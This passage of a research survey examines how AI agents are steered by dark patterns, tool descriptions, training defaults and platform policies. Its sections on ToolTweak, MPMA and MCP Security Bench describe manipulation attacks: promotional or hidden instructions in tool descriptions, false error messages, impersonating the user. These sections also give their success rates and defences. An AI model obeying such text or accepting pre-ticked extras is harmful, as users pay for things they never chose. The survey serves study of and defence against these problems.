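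Cuvin and colleagues tested a second model that looked for dark patterns and told the agent what to avoid. This reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 28.6% on average, compared with 12% for definitions and examples in the system prompt. Both methods helped most with urgency and social pressure, and less with patterns that took extra steps to avoid. Ersoy and colleagues found that agents given step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern still fell for it 43% of the time.

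A second model can also check each click before the agent makes it. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a checker in *Don't Click That*, with a much larger penalty for approving a deceptive click than for blocking a good one, and report a 53.8% reduction in deception. The guidance it learned includes a rule never to assume that a pre-ticked box is in the user's favour. But an agent accepts a ticked box by leaving it alone, so there may be no suspicious click to block. The training labels a click by where it lands on the screen, so a click on "pay" would look legitimate. To catch pre-ticked insurance, for example, the checker would have to consider everything that pressing "pay" confirms.

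*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent for permissions that depend on the user's preferences. It would make routine consent choices from a user profile, pass unclear or risky ones to the user, and let the user review its reasons later. The design would suit cases where an agent mistakes a box ticked by the website for the user's consent, but it is a proposal without test results.

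### Whether a supervisor catches the box

In the second part of their study, Tang and colleagues had 22 people do eight of the 16 tasks themselves and supervise Operator on the other eight. The participants didn't know the study was about dark patterns. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

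People avoided the advertising consent box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising. With 22 participants, that is probably four people out of 12 compared with eight out of ten. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten of the 16 patterns, the same for four and lower for two.

Much of this improvement may have come from Operator. In the first part of the study, it avoided 11 patterns without help, and the supervised avoidance rate for those patterns was 91% to 100%. The table shows the five patterns it had stopped to ask about.

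| Pattern | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected advertising consent | 33% | 80% |
| Consent box with confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25% | 50% |
| Data sharing hidden in long terms | 20% | 33% |
| Required account before commenting | 40% | 25% |

A question from the agent seems to help people notice a ticked box, but they still often approve the choice the site's design favors. In the last three cases, they could avoid the pattern only by giving up the task, so approval was not always a mistake. For example, someone who wants to post a comment may reasonably decide to create an account.

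Supervision may also have made people less observant. They reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or tab that Operator had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People could still avoid a pattern without recognising it by skipping the task when Operator did something unexpected.

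Tang and colleagues did not test people supervising the four agents that had left the box ticked without asking. Supervisors of those agents would have to notice the box unaided, which only a third of people did when doing the task themselves. It would probably be harder to notice while watching a fast-moving agent.

Asking for confirmation also doesn't protect users who always approve. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's computer-use agent often asked for confirmation, and an automated responder approved its permission requests. The agent avoided preselected options only 24% of the time, perhaps partly because the responder never refused.

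Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmation requests show what the agent inspected and which suspicious elements it found. For the flight to Lisbon, the agent could ask "The airline has added insurance for €24. Keep it?" instead of "Place this order?", which is easy to approve quickly, so that the user knows what there is to decide.

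## How tool authors influence which tool an agent calls

An agent booking a flight must first choose a search tool, and several companies may offer one. The user rarely sees which tool the agent picks, and nearly all the agent's information about each tool comes from the company that supplies it.

### From request to tool call

If thousands of tools are available, the scaffold first searches for a short list of tools that match the request. It then adds each listed tool's name, description and parameters (the fields the tool needs filled in, such as "origin" and "date" for a flight search) to the model's prompt. The model compares the tools with the request and writes a call to one of them, with a value for each field. The model never sees the tool's code, so it can't check whether a tool described as fetching live fares does so.

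The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools that other people have built. Each developer runs a server that sends the agent's software the name, description and parameters of each tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of security threats to MCP, points out that the description is free text that the protocol does not check.

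An agent relies on a tool's author to explain what the tool does, but the author may also have a reason to promote it, since some authors earn money each time their tool is called. Sellers who write product titles are in the same position, but a shop page usually also shows ratings and reviews, while an agent choosing a tool often has only the text that the tools' authors wrote.

Many tools do the same job, so an agent connected to several of them needs some way to choose. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed records of 367,174 tools from five public directories. After removing duplicates, it found 288 tools that send email, 169 of which had the same name.

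### Measuring bias among interchangeable tools

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took real tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, and sorted them into ten groups of five tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five tools could answer, and the researchers removed requests that favoured one provider. Each of seven models then handled every request five times. The researchers rotated the list of tools between attempts so that each tool came first once.

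They measured bias by comparing each tool's share of the calls with an even split. For K tools,

Bias = ½ × (|share₁ − 1/K| + |share₂ − 1/K| + … + |share_K − 1/K|)

Suppose five weather tools receive 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the calls. An even split would give each tool 20%, so the differences are 30, 10, 10, 10 and 20 points. Half their sum of 80 is 40, so the bias is 0.40. This is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, the highest possible bias is 0.80, when one tool receives every call.

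The researchers applied the same formula to positions in the list and then averaged the two scores.

| Model | Bias between tools | Bias between positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
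| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The averages understate the bias. A model that always called the same tool would score 0.80 for tools and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that tool in every position equally often. A model that always called the first tool listed would score 0 for tools and 0.80 for positions. Both would average 0.40, so the 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek is close to the average for a model that followed either rule without exception.

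Models relied more on a tool's position when no tool in the group stood out. Most models favoured the same tools, so a provider that gets few calls from one model will probably get few from others. Some tools received about ten times as many calls as others that did the same job.

An even split is the right benchmark only if the tools are equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues matched them by function but did not compare their speed, accuracy or price. If the tools were equally good, a fixed preference would harm only the other four providers, which would lose income because these marketplaces commonly charge per request.

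### Description, name, order and parameters

To find out which parts of the text affect the choice, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced some of them with random characters and used the same formula to measure how much the choices shifted. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, shifted 45% of the calls on average. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects.

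Exchanging two tools' descriptions reversed their popularity in one group but made almost no difference in another. Across the 50 tools, the best predictor of popularity was how closely a description resembled the users' requests, but together, all the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Removing information did not make the models neutral. Gemini's choices became more uneven when the descriptions were gibberish, so it must have had some other basis for preferring certain tools.

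Li and colleagues ran similar tests in August and September 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's text at a time and found that the parameters usually mattered most. Blankenstein and colleagues had found the parameters least important, but they had scrambled only the explanations of the fields, whereas Li and colleagues changed the fields' names and structure. In one test, two tools could both send the email and differed only in the name of the address field. When the field was named "to" in one tool and "recipient_id" in the other, the second tool received between 1% and 10% of the calls. Renaming "recipient_id" to "receiver" raised that share to between 35% and 51%. The models probably took "recipient_id" to mean an account number, a sensible reading, and the user had not given one.

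Tool order mattered most when the tools were hard to tell apart. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. But when the user wanted to copy another person into an email and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool every time, even when it came second. The shopping agents in ABxLab also relied most on viewing order when ratings and prices were equal.

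A model may also favour a tool because the tool's name appeared in its training data. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B further training on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, then barely changed, ending at 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would have given it. At least at this scale, exposure in training can therefore make a rarely used tool much more common without making it dominant. Exposure may matter more for coding agents, which often pick software from memory without reading any description.

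### What edited descriptions can do

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much a tool's author gains by rewriting only its description. For each of 258 tasks that a single tool could solve, they gave the model two copies of the tool and edited one copy's description. They ran each task with the copies in both orders, because order alone had a large effect. When the two copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80% of the tasks and the second in 14%.

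The table shows how many times as often the models correctly used the edited copy as the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim of superiority and priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim of many users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| More professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
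| Several changes combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

None of these changes improved the tool. Some could help an agent, since a usage example shows how to fill in the fields and a maintained tool is less likely to break. The claim of superiority was the most effective single change, though it contained no information about the task.

In a wider test of ten models, the reasoning model o4-mini responded most strongly to that claim. It correctly used the copy with the claim in 87% of tasks and the plain copy in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, though one model is weak evidence for that. The effect on o4-mini was much smaller when the description combined several kinds of promotion. It used that copy in 45% of tasks and the plain one in 38%.

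These results seem to conflict with *BiasBusters*, which found little relation between the number of promotional words in a tool's description and the tool's popularity. But *BiasBusters* compared only 50 existing tools, which differed in many other ways, and it counted mild terms of praise. Faghih and colleagues changed one thing at a time and tested much stronger claims, so their experiment is better evidence of the effects promotion can have.

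Both copies worked identically, and GPT-4.1 completed about 80% of the tasks with or without the edits. The experiment shows that a boast can lead an agent to choose one of two equivalent tools, but not that it can lead an agent to choose a worse one. Li and colleagues' email test suggests some protection against that, since the need for a particular field outweighed position. They did not test whether it would also outweigh a boast.

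### Deliberate manipulation

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite one tool's name and description so that agents would choose it more often over up to five competing tools. The tool's share of calls rose from about 20% to 34% with Llama 3.1 8B, 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 82% with DeepSeek. Fixed promotional text did better than the tailored rewriting on five of the six models, so a tool author needs little skill to gain an advantage.

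Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, named this kind of influence a preference manipulation attack. They placed one manipulated MCP server among five competitors that offered the same function, and repeated the test for eight kinds of service, such as weather and web search. When the manipulated server's description contained open boasts, the models chose it for every request in almost all settings. When the description used subtler text in the style of advertising, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the server for 92% of requests on average, DeepSeek-V3 for 79%, Qwen3 235B for 74%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63% and GPT-4o for 22%.

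Wang and colleagues compare these rates with an assumed baseline of 16.7%, the share each of six servers would get from an even split. The results in *BiasBusters* make this assumption doubtful, because models often favour one of several equivalent tools even without manipulation. Each figure for a service also rests on only ten requests. Chance preferences are unlikely to explain why open boasts won nearly everywhere, but GPT-4o's 22% may not be an effect of manipulation.

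The subtler descriptions were also hard to detect. When Wang and colleagues asked five language models to flag suspicious text, the models flagged 37.5% of the open boasts, 10% of the original, honest descriptions, and at most 5% of the most polished advertising. A reviewer who relied on this check would reject honest tools at a higher rate than tools with the most polished advertising.

Manipulation can also backfire when most sellers do it. In a small test with a single service, six of eight servers used manipulated text. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always chose one of the two plain servers, and their responses cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 always chose a server with manipulated text.

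The promoted tools in the studies above worked as intended. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested promotion as the first step of an attack that harms the user. Across ten models and 12 kinds of attack, 40% of attempts succeeded. The benchmark tested promotion only in combination with another technique. These combinations succeeded in 43% of attempts when the tool requested information it did not need, 30% when it returned a false error message with new instructions, and 32% when it posed as the user.

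A combined attack succeeds only if the agent picks the promoted tool and then does the harmful thing, so these rates understate how often promotion worked. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when the tool requested unnecessary information, but at most 1% of the time when it used false errors or impersonation. Those two tricks also failed almost every time in separate tests of GPT-5 without promotion. Their low success rates therefore don't show which tool GPT-5 picked, but the 86% rate suggests that it usually picked the promoted one.

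### Advertising or attack

Shen and colleagues list preference manipulation as number 15 of their 38 threats. It affects only the agent's choice of tool and leaves the tool's code unchanged. They place it in the category "Semantic Manipulation & Poisoning" and class it as tampering under STRIDE, a standard security scheme. They list hidden instructions in a tool's description as a separate threat, number 10.

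Tampering is an awkward label for this, because it usually means altering something without permission, and tool authors are entitled to write their own descriptions. The taxonomy's examples include common words of praise that also appear in honest advertisements. In its scenarios, the harm comes from what the promoted tool does afterwards, such as recording payment details. Sneh and colleagues describe their attacker as a legitimate provider competing in a marketplace, and compare the method to A/B testing, in which businesses try different texts and keep the one that sells best.

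Honest and dishonest tool authors both have a financial motive to influence which tool an agent calls. Wang and colleagues estimate that manipulation could shift more than $200,000 a year between providers of web search alone. The estimate depends on rough assumptions, including that 1% of users pay and each of them makes ten calls a day.

One could draw the line at whether a description is true. If a flight-search tool's description says it covers 900 airlines, that sentence helps the agent when it is true but is deceptive if the tool covers only 90. Nobody can tell which is the case from the text alone, and a vague claim of quality may be neither true nor false. Consumer law in many countries tolerates vague boasts because it assumes that buyers will discount them, but the models in Faghih and colleagues' tests gave such boasts weight.

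Another possible rule is to let tool descriptions contain information but not instructions. This would block text that tells the model to prefer one company's tool, but it would also block useful guidance, such as an instruction to look up an airport's code before searching for flights. A narrower rule could allow instructions on how to use a tool but forbid instructions to choose it over competitors. Even that would permit the polished advertising in *MPMA*, which influenced most of the models without explicitly telling them to choose a tool.

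Whether a tool's description is honest promotion or manipulation matters less to the user than whether the tool is good. Honest promotion can lead an agent to a slow, expensive service, and a manipulative description can lead it to the best tool on the list. The platform that hosts the tools, however, needs the distinction to decide which tool authors to remove, and a broad definition of attack would cover much ordinary marketing.

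### Defences

Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language removes the promotion before the model chooses a tool. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a defence that strips commands and artificial urgency from each description and keeps a factual account of the tool's purpose. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions made choices more even but did not solve the problem. A rewriter can delete an instruction to use a flight tool first, but it cannot verify the claim that the tool covers 900 airlines.

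Platforms could also scan tool descriptions for suspicious patterns and reject any that match. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that scanning alone rejected fewer than half of its attack scenarios, and that none of the frameworks it measured offered scanning. A more elaborate detector in Zhang and colleagues' tests reduced attack success from 40% to 29% across all 12 kinds of attack, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed from 57% to 49%. The trade-off was clearly poor for GPT-5, with attack success falling from 37% to 33% and task completion from 84% to 70%.

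Verified metadata addresses a different weakness. According to Shen and colleagues, a server's owner can replace a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, and current MCP applications don't alert the user. If tool authors had to sign their descriptions cryptographically, the agent's software could confirm who wrote the text and detect any change. A signature wouldn't show that a description is true, however, because a company can sign false claims. Shen and colleagues also recommend limiting the choice to a trusted set of tools and asking the user before sensitive operations.

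Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A small model, Qwen3 14B, first lists the tools that can do the job, and the software then picks one of them at random. This method reduced GPT-4.1 mini's bias between tools from 0.34 to 0.11 and its bias between positions from 0.42 to 0.08. Promoting a tool would then gain its author little, unless the promotion also influenced the model that makes the list.

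The researchers tested that model separately on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each. Nearly all the tools it listed (99.6%) were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable tools overall and 23% when only two were suitable. The method also requires an extra model call for every choice, and a company could still gain calls by listing several copies of the same tool.

A larger drawback of random choice is that it treats the tools as equals. Suppose one of five flight-search tools fails 20% of the time and the others fail 2% of the time. Choosing at random leads to failure in 5.6% of searches on average, compared with 20% for an agent that always calls the least reliable tool and 2% for one that always calls one of the others. Shuffling the list is a milder measure that prevents any tool from always benefiting from the first position, while still letting the model act on real differences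 between the tools.

To tell good tools from bad ones, an agent needs evidence that the tools' authors did not write. Faghih and colleagues suggest collecting records of how tools have performed for other agents, through a trusted third party or a decentralised system. They have not built such a system, which would have to keep out fake records and give new tools a chance to build up real ones. Choosing tools at random could help new tools do this, because an agent that always calls the first of five flight-search tools produces no record of how often the other four fail.

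## What model developers and platforms decide in advance

An agent sometimes has no tool descriptions to read. When a user asks a coding agent to add payments to a website without naming a payment company, the agent often picks one based on what it learned in training. The company that trained the model has then influenced the choice before the user typed anything. Shopping platforms can step in even earlier by deciding whether an agent may access the shop.

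### What Claude Code picks when nobody names a product

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits a software project's files and runs commands. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 of its responses to requests that named no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use". The requests covered 20 categories, from payments to testing, and four small projects. Not every category suited every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. The researchers ran each combination three times on each of three Claude models and reset the project's files between runs so that one pick could not influence the next.

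A separate Claude Code agent counted the picks by reading each response and recording its main recommendation. It found a main recommendation in 2,073 responses (85%). In more than half of the others, Claude Code had asked a question or requested permission before continuing. The counting involved some judgment. In the report's example, a response that recommended the PostgreSQL database with Drizzle, a library for working with databases, counted as a pick for Drizzle. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that using a Claude agent to judge Claude's responses could introduce systematic error.

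| What the user needed | Most common pick | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting for a JavaScript project | Vercel | 100% |
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Ready-made interface parts | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Monitoring | Sentry | 63% |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 58% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn features on and off) | Built its own | 69% |
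| User login | Built its own | 48% |

Claude Code rarely chose some well-known products. Redux, a popular library for managing an application's data, was never its main recommendation in 88 picks, although Claude Code mentioned it 23 times. Claude Code also never chose Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services as its main recommendation for hosting.

Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 cases, 12% of all picks. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand and judged about 80% to be genuine, which suggests a true total of around 200. That is still more than the 152 picks for GitHub Actions, the most popular product, but home-made code competed in 12 categories and GitHub Actions competed in one.

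Claude Code chose the same product about 76% of the time when a request was reworded. The project mattered more, since Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript project but mostly Railway for the Python one. Users would want this if the two hosts suit different languages. The study did not measure product quality, so Stripe's 91% share could reflect its quality, its frequency in the training text, or both.

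### How a pick becomes the user's default

A coding agent's choice of product can work like an insurance box that an airline has already ticked. The agent installs the product, writes the code that connects to it and saves the result, and the product stays unless the user objects.

Many users will not know there was anything to object to. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) describes a person with no software background who builds a travel app and asks for the entries to still be there when the app reopens. Claude Code answers that this needs a database, recommends one called Neon and gives reasons. The user accepts and now has an account with a database company.

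Before installation, the user can change the agent's pick with a one-sentence instruction. After three months, replacing a payment company may mean rewriting code and moving customers' billing details, so the user has good reasons to keep a product they never compared with alternatives.

The people who train and run a model can influence which software a coding agent picks in several ways. Ong notes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that the extracted system prompts of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex name no preferred frameworks. Claude Code's prompt instructs it to follow the existing project's conventions, which gives little guidance when the project is new. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 does suggest particular products for building websites, and the online workspace where Codex runs comes with some languages and programs already installed. Outside companies also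 supply instructions in files that developers copy into their projects.

Ong considers training data the strongest influence and describes a loop in which agents recommend common products, more projects use them, and those projects become training data for the next model. Nobody has measured the whole loop. Blankenstein and colleagues tested one part of it and found that adding training text about a rarely used tool increased calls to that tool.

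### Different agents have different defaults

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (March 2026), from Amplifying, the company where Ong and Vikati did the first study, compared two agents on the same requests. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 and Codex ran GPT-5.3, and together they made 1,452 picks across five projects and 12 categories. Their most common pick was the same in seven categories. In six of them, both agents most often chose to build a solution from scratch. In the seventh, both most often chose Grafana for collecting logs, the only product they agreed on.

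The three Claude models in the first study agreed on 18 of 20 categories within each programming language. The two studies used different categories, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that switching to another company's agent changes the defaults more than switching between one company's models.

Armature ran a larger study of 16,893 sessions and published 5,292 of them. It tested three coding agents from different companies, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All three picked the same product in only 42% of comparable cases. For a voice feature, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's own voice service, and Cursor picked Vapi.

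The agents also differed in how often they searched the web. Codex searched in 94% of sessions, Cursor in about two thirds and Claude Code in about 30%. Claude Code searched around 80% of the time when it needed a product from a newer category, which it had probably learned less about. An agent that relies on memory will tend to miss products that appeared or improved after its training.

Searching exposes the agent to suppliers' own pages instead. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), which summarises Armature's results, reports that agents regularly chose a competitor over the email service Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan keeps records for one day. That limit matters only to some users. Being well known did not guarantee being picked either, since agents mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions and never chose it.

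Armature says that it "sells growth services to dev tools" and that the study is part of its work on influencing what coding agents choose. It therefore gains if software companies believe that agents' choices matter and that someone can change them. Amplifying also has a commercial interest, because it sells companies measurements of how often agents choose their products. Both have published their methods, and Armature has published full records of a third of its sessions, which makes the counts easier to check. The two thirds it has held back are a bigger concern, because an AI model helped decide which sessions were valid.

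Armature reports in its description of its method that agents' default choices changed when the scaffold let them ask a question. When the first message told the agent to implement a solution without asking anything, the agent built more things itself because it could not get permission to use an outside service. Armature then added a simulated user, played by a Gemini model, who let the agent make a recommendation first and always accepted it. Although the simulated user never expressed a preference, agents that had always used Amazon's file storage now sometimes chose a cheaper competitor.

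### Whether models favour their maker's products

Claude Code and Codex differed most sharply in how often they recommended products that one of their makers owns. Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of responses about such programs, and Codex did in 13%. OpenAI bought Statsig, which manages feature flags. Codex recommended it in 27% of responses, and Claude Code never did.

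Amplifying calls these gaps correlational, and its data also include gaps of 30 to 40 points that ownership doesn't explain. Codex picked Cloudflare's service for running code near users 49% of the time and Claude Code 9%, although OpenAI doesn't own Cloudflare. Claude Code picked Twilio for messages 59% of the time and Codex 25%, although Anthropic doesn't own Twilio. The Bun result also comes from only 30 responses per agent, on two projects. Comparing models trained before and after each purchase would be a better test.

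Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, used a stronger design. They gave 13 models 20 programming tasks for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. Ten models had links to one of those companies, and three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not. The measure subtracts what unconnected models do:

Provider bias = share of a model's outputs that use its own provider − share of unconnected models' outputs that use that provider

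Suppose Google's model uses Google services in 60% of its programs and the unconnected models use them in 40%. The bias is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the unconnected models' rate accounts for services that most models use, regardless of who developed them. For one messaging task, every model used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. Google's models showed no bias on that task because the unconnected models used the same service.

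| Model | Single pieces of code | Agent building a whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI, counted with Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

Six of the ten connected models showed a significant bias when they wrote single pieces of code. All seven that the researchers also tested as agents leaned towards their own provider, and the bias grew significantly for six of them. Showing the models a list of alternatives cut Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

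Early picks also tended to last. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in a project's first file, it chose Google services 90% of the time in later files that did unrelated jobs, such as translating text. Much of this could reflect a general preference for Google, since the model started with Google in 76% of projects. Qwen 3.6 Plus offers better evidence that the first pick matters. It started with services from its maker, Alibaba, in only 4.5% of projects, but in those projects it used Alibaba for 78% of later choices. The 78% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about nine of 200 projects. Staying with one cloud company can also be sensible, since it gives the user one account and one bill.

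Catal and colleagues warn against inferring intent from the results. A company's model may have seen more of that company's documentation without anyone planning the outcome. The effect on a user who wanted a neutral choice is the same whether or not anyone intended it. The study included no Anthropic models, so it can't settle the question about Bun.

### Which shops let agents in

A shopping agent can have neutral preferences and still choose badly if it can't see the best offer. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Other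 companies made different decisions.

| Company | Policy on outside agents, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them and builds its own |
| Walmart | Lets approved assistants search, fill a cart, order and track deliveries |
| Shopify | Welcomed Muse |
| QVC | Allows agents to place orders and pay |
| Tapestry | Offers its products in Google's AI services, but agents can't use the checkout on its own site |

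Goswami (2026) reports Shopify's decision in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, and PYMNTS reports those of QVC and Tapestry in *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Retailers were still split in November, when Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retail sites accepted agents and others, including Amazon, blocked them.

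Amazon's reasons may be genuine, because an outside agent that logs in as a customer can see order history and spend money, but it also has a commercial reason. *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion and quotes retail analysts who think the company is protecting that business and its knowledge of customers. Brands pay for places in search results because shoppers look at them. If Muse compares products across several shops and presents one to the customer, Amazon may still deliver that product but won't know which others Muse considered.

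Suppose a user asks Muse for the cheapest kettle of a certain kind. It costs $25 on Amazon and $29 at Walmart. Muse can't access the Amazon offer, so it buys from Walmart, and the user pays $4 more without learning that the search left out Amazon. An assistant could prevent this misunderstanding by listing the shops it could not check. Such gaps are likely to matter, since PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own site.

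*Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) describes the conditions Walmart sets for admitting agents, including purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. Huxiu reports that Walmart also plans to let customers see what each assistant bought, set a spending limit, require approval for every order and switch an assistant off. These controls help when an agent makes a mistake, especially because a bank may treat the purchase as one the customer authorised. But Walmart decides which assistants to approve. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Google's assistant can therefore influence the choice of product, but Walmart controls the step at which shops usually offer extras.

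### Who orders the offers

Agents and shops need a common format to exchange offers and orders. Google has announced one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, to connect AI services, merchants and payment companies. A common format makes it easier for a small shop to sell through an assistant, but it doesn't by itself determine which offers a shop returns to a particular agent or which ones the assistant puts first. Both can follow the format correctly even if the shop leaves out its cheapest product and the assistant drops half the offers it receives.

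Users therefore depend on what assistant makers say about ranking. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each purchase. It said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance, and that it did not favour products with Instant Checkout. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT considers price, availability, quality and whether the merchant has Instant Checkout. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns only the choice of seller, but a merchant that paid the fee could still gain an advantage over one that did not. In January 2026 OpenAI announced tests of advertisements in ChatGPT and said that it would label them and that they would not influence the answers.

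A user can't check such a promise from one conversation. Someone would have to send the same request many times and compare the results for merchants that pay with the results for similar merchants that don't.

### Why an honest agent can leave shoppers worse off

In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show mathematically that a platform's assistant can harm its users even without hidden payments. In their model, the AI knows exactly what each shopper wants and ranks every product honestly.

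Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality, A, B and C. A platform hosts two of them and takes a commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers see only those two. With AI they can also reach the third, much as Amazon's Buy for Me feature lets customers buy from other merchants' sites. What a shopper gains from a purchase is

Benefit = value the shopper puts on a point of quality × points of quality − price

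Shoppers in the model give full weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between the products, and too little weight to the other. The platform can offer AI in two forms. Under assistance, the AI shows the two products with the highest true benefit and the shopper chooses. Under delegation, the AI picks the best one and the shopper only approves the purchase.

An AI assistant can mislead a shopper even when it shows the best product. Suppose product A has 5 points of quality, B has 2 and C has 1. A point is worth $10 to the shopper, who treats it as worth only $6.50 when price stands out. Without the assistant, the shop offers A at $26 and C at $2. A's four extra points feel worth $26 and cost $24 more, so the shopper buys A and gains $24 ($50 in value minus the $26 price). With the assistant, the shopper sees A at $25 and B at $5. A's three extra points feel worth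 $19.50 but cost $20 more, so the shopper buys B and gains $15 ($20 minus $5). The shopper ends up $9 worse off even though A was still on offer at a lower price, which Guo and colleagues call the alignment paradox.

Shoppers who pay too much attention to price give quality too little weight. Delegating the choice to an AI that gives quality its full weight removes this mistake, and no shopper can lose from it if prices stay fixed. But sellers set their prices knowing how buyers will choose. The maker of the best product has to keep its price low when people choose for themselves, and can charge more when the AI chooses for them.

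The next table applies the paper's price formulas to the same three qualities. In this example, the amount shoppers would pay for a point of quality is spread evenly from $0 to $18, and people give quality 65% of its proper weight when price stands out. The platform makes the most profit by hosting A and C if there is no AI, and by hosting A and B and offering delegation if there is.

| | No AI, hosting A and C | Delegation, hosting A and B |
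|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $24.63 | $29.00 |
| Price of B | Shoppers don't see it | $4.00 |
| Price of C | $2.46 | $1.00 |
| Sales that earn commission, per shopper | $13.61 | $16.76 |
| Average benefit per shopper | $22.91 | $22.06 |

The platform's commission income rises by 23%, while the average shopper loses 85 cents. The shoppers who lose are those who buy A, slightly more than half of the total, because they pay $4.37 more for the same product. Many of the others gain because C is cheaper or because they can now buy B.

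Guo and colleagues prove that the platform earns at least as much from delegation as from assistance wherever both forms lead to stable prices. In the example, the platform hosts A and B because they bring in the most commission. The AI can reach all three products anyway, so hosting affects only which sales earn commission. None of this depends on what is best for shoppers. With other qualities, the same design can benefit both shoppers and the platform, harm both, or help shoppers at the platform's expense. If shoppers in the example gave quality 80% of its weight instead of 65%, prices without AI would be higher and shoppers would gain from delegation.

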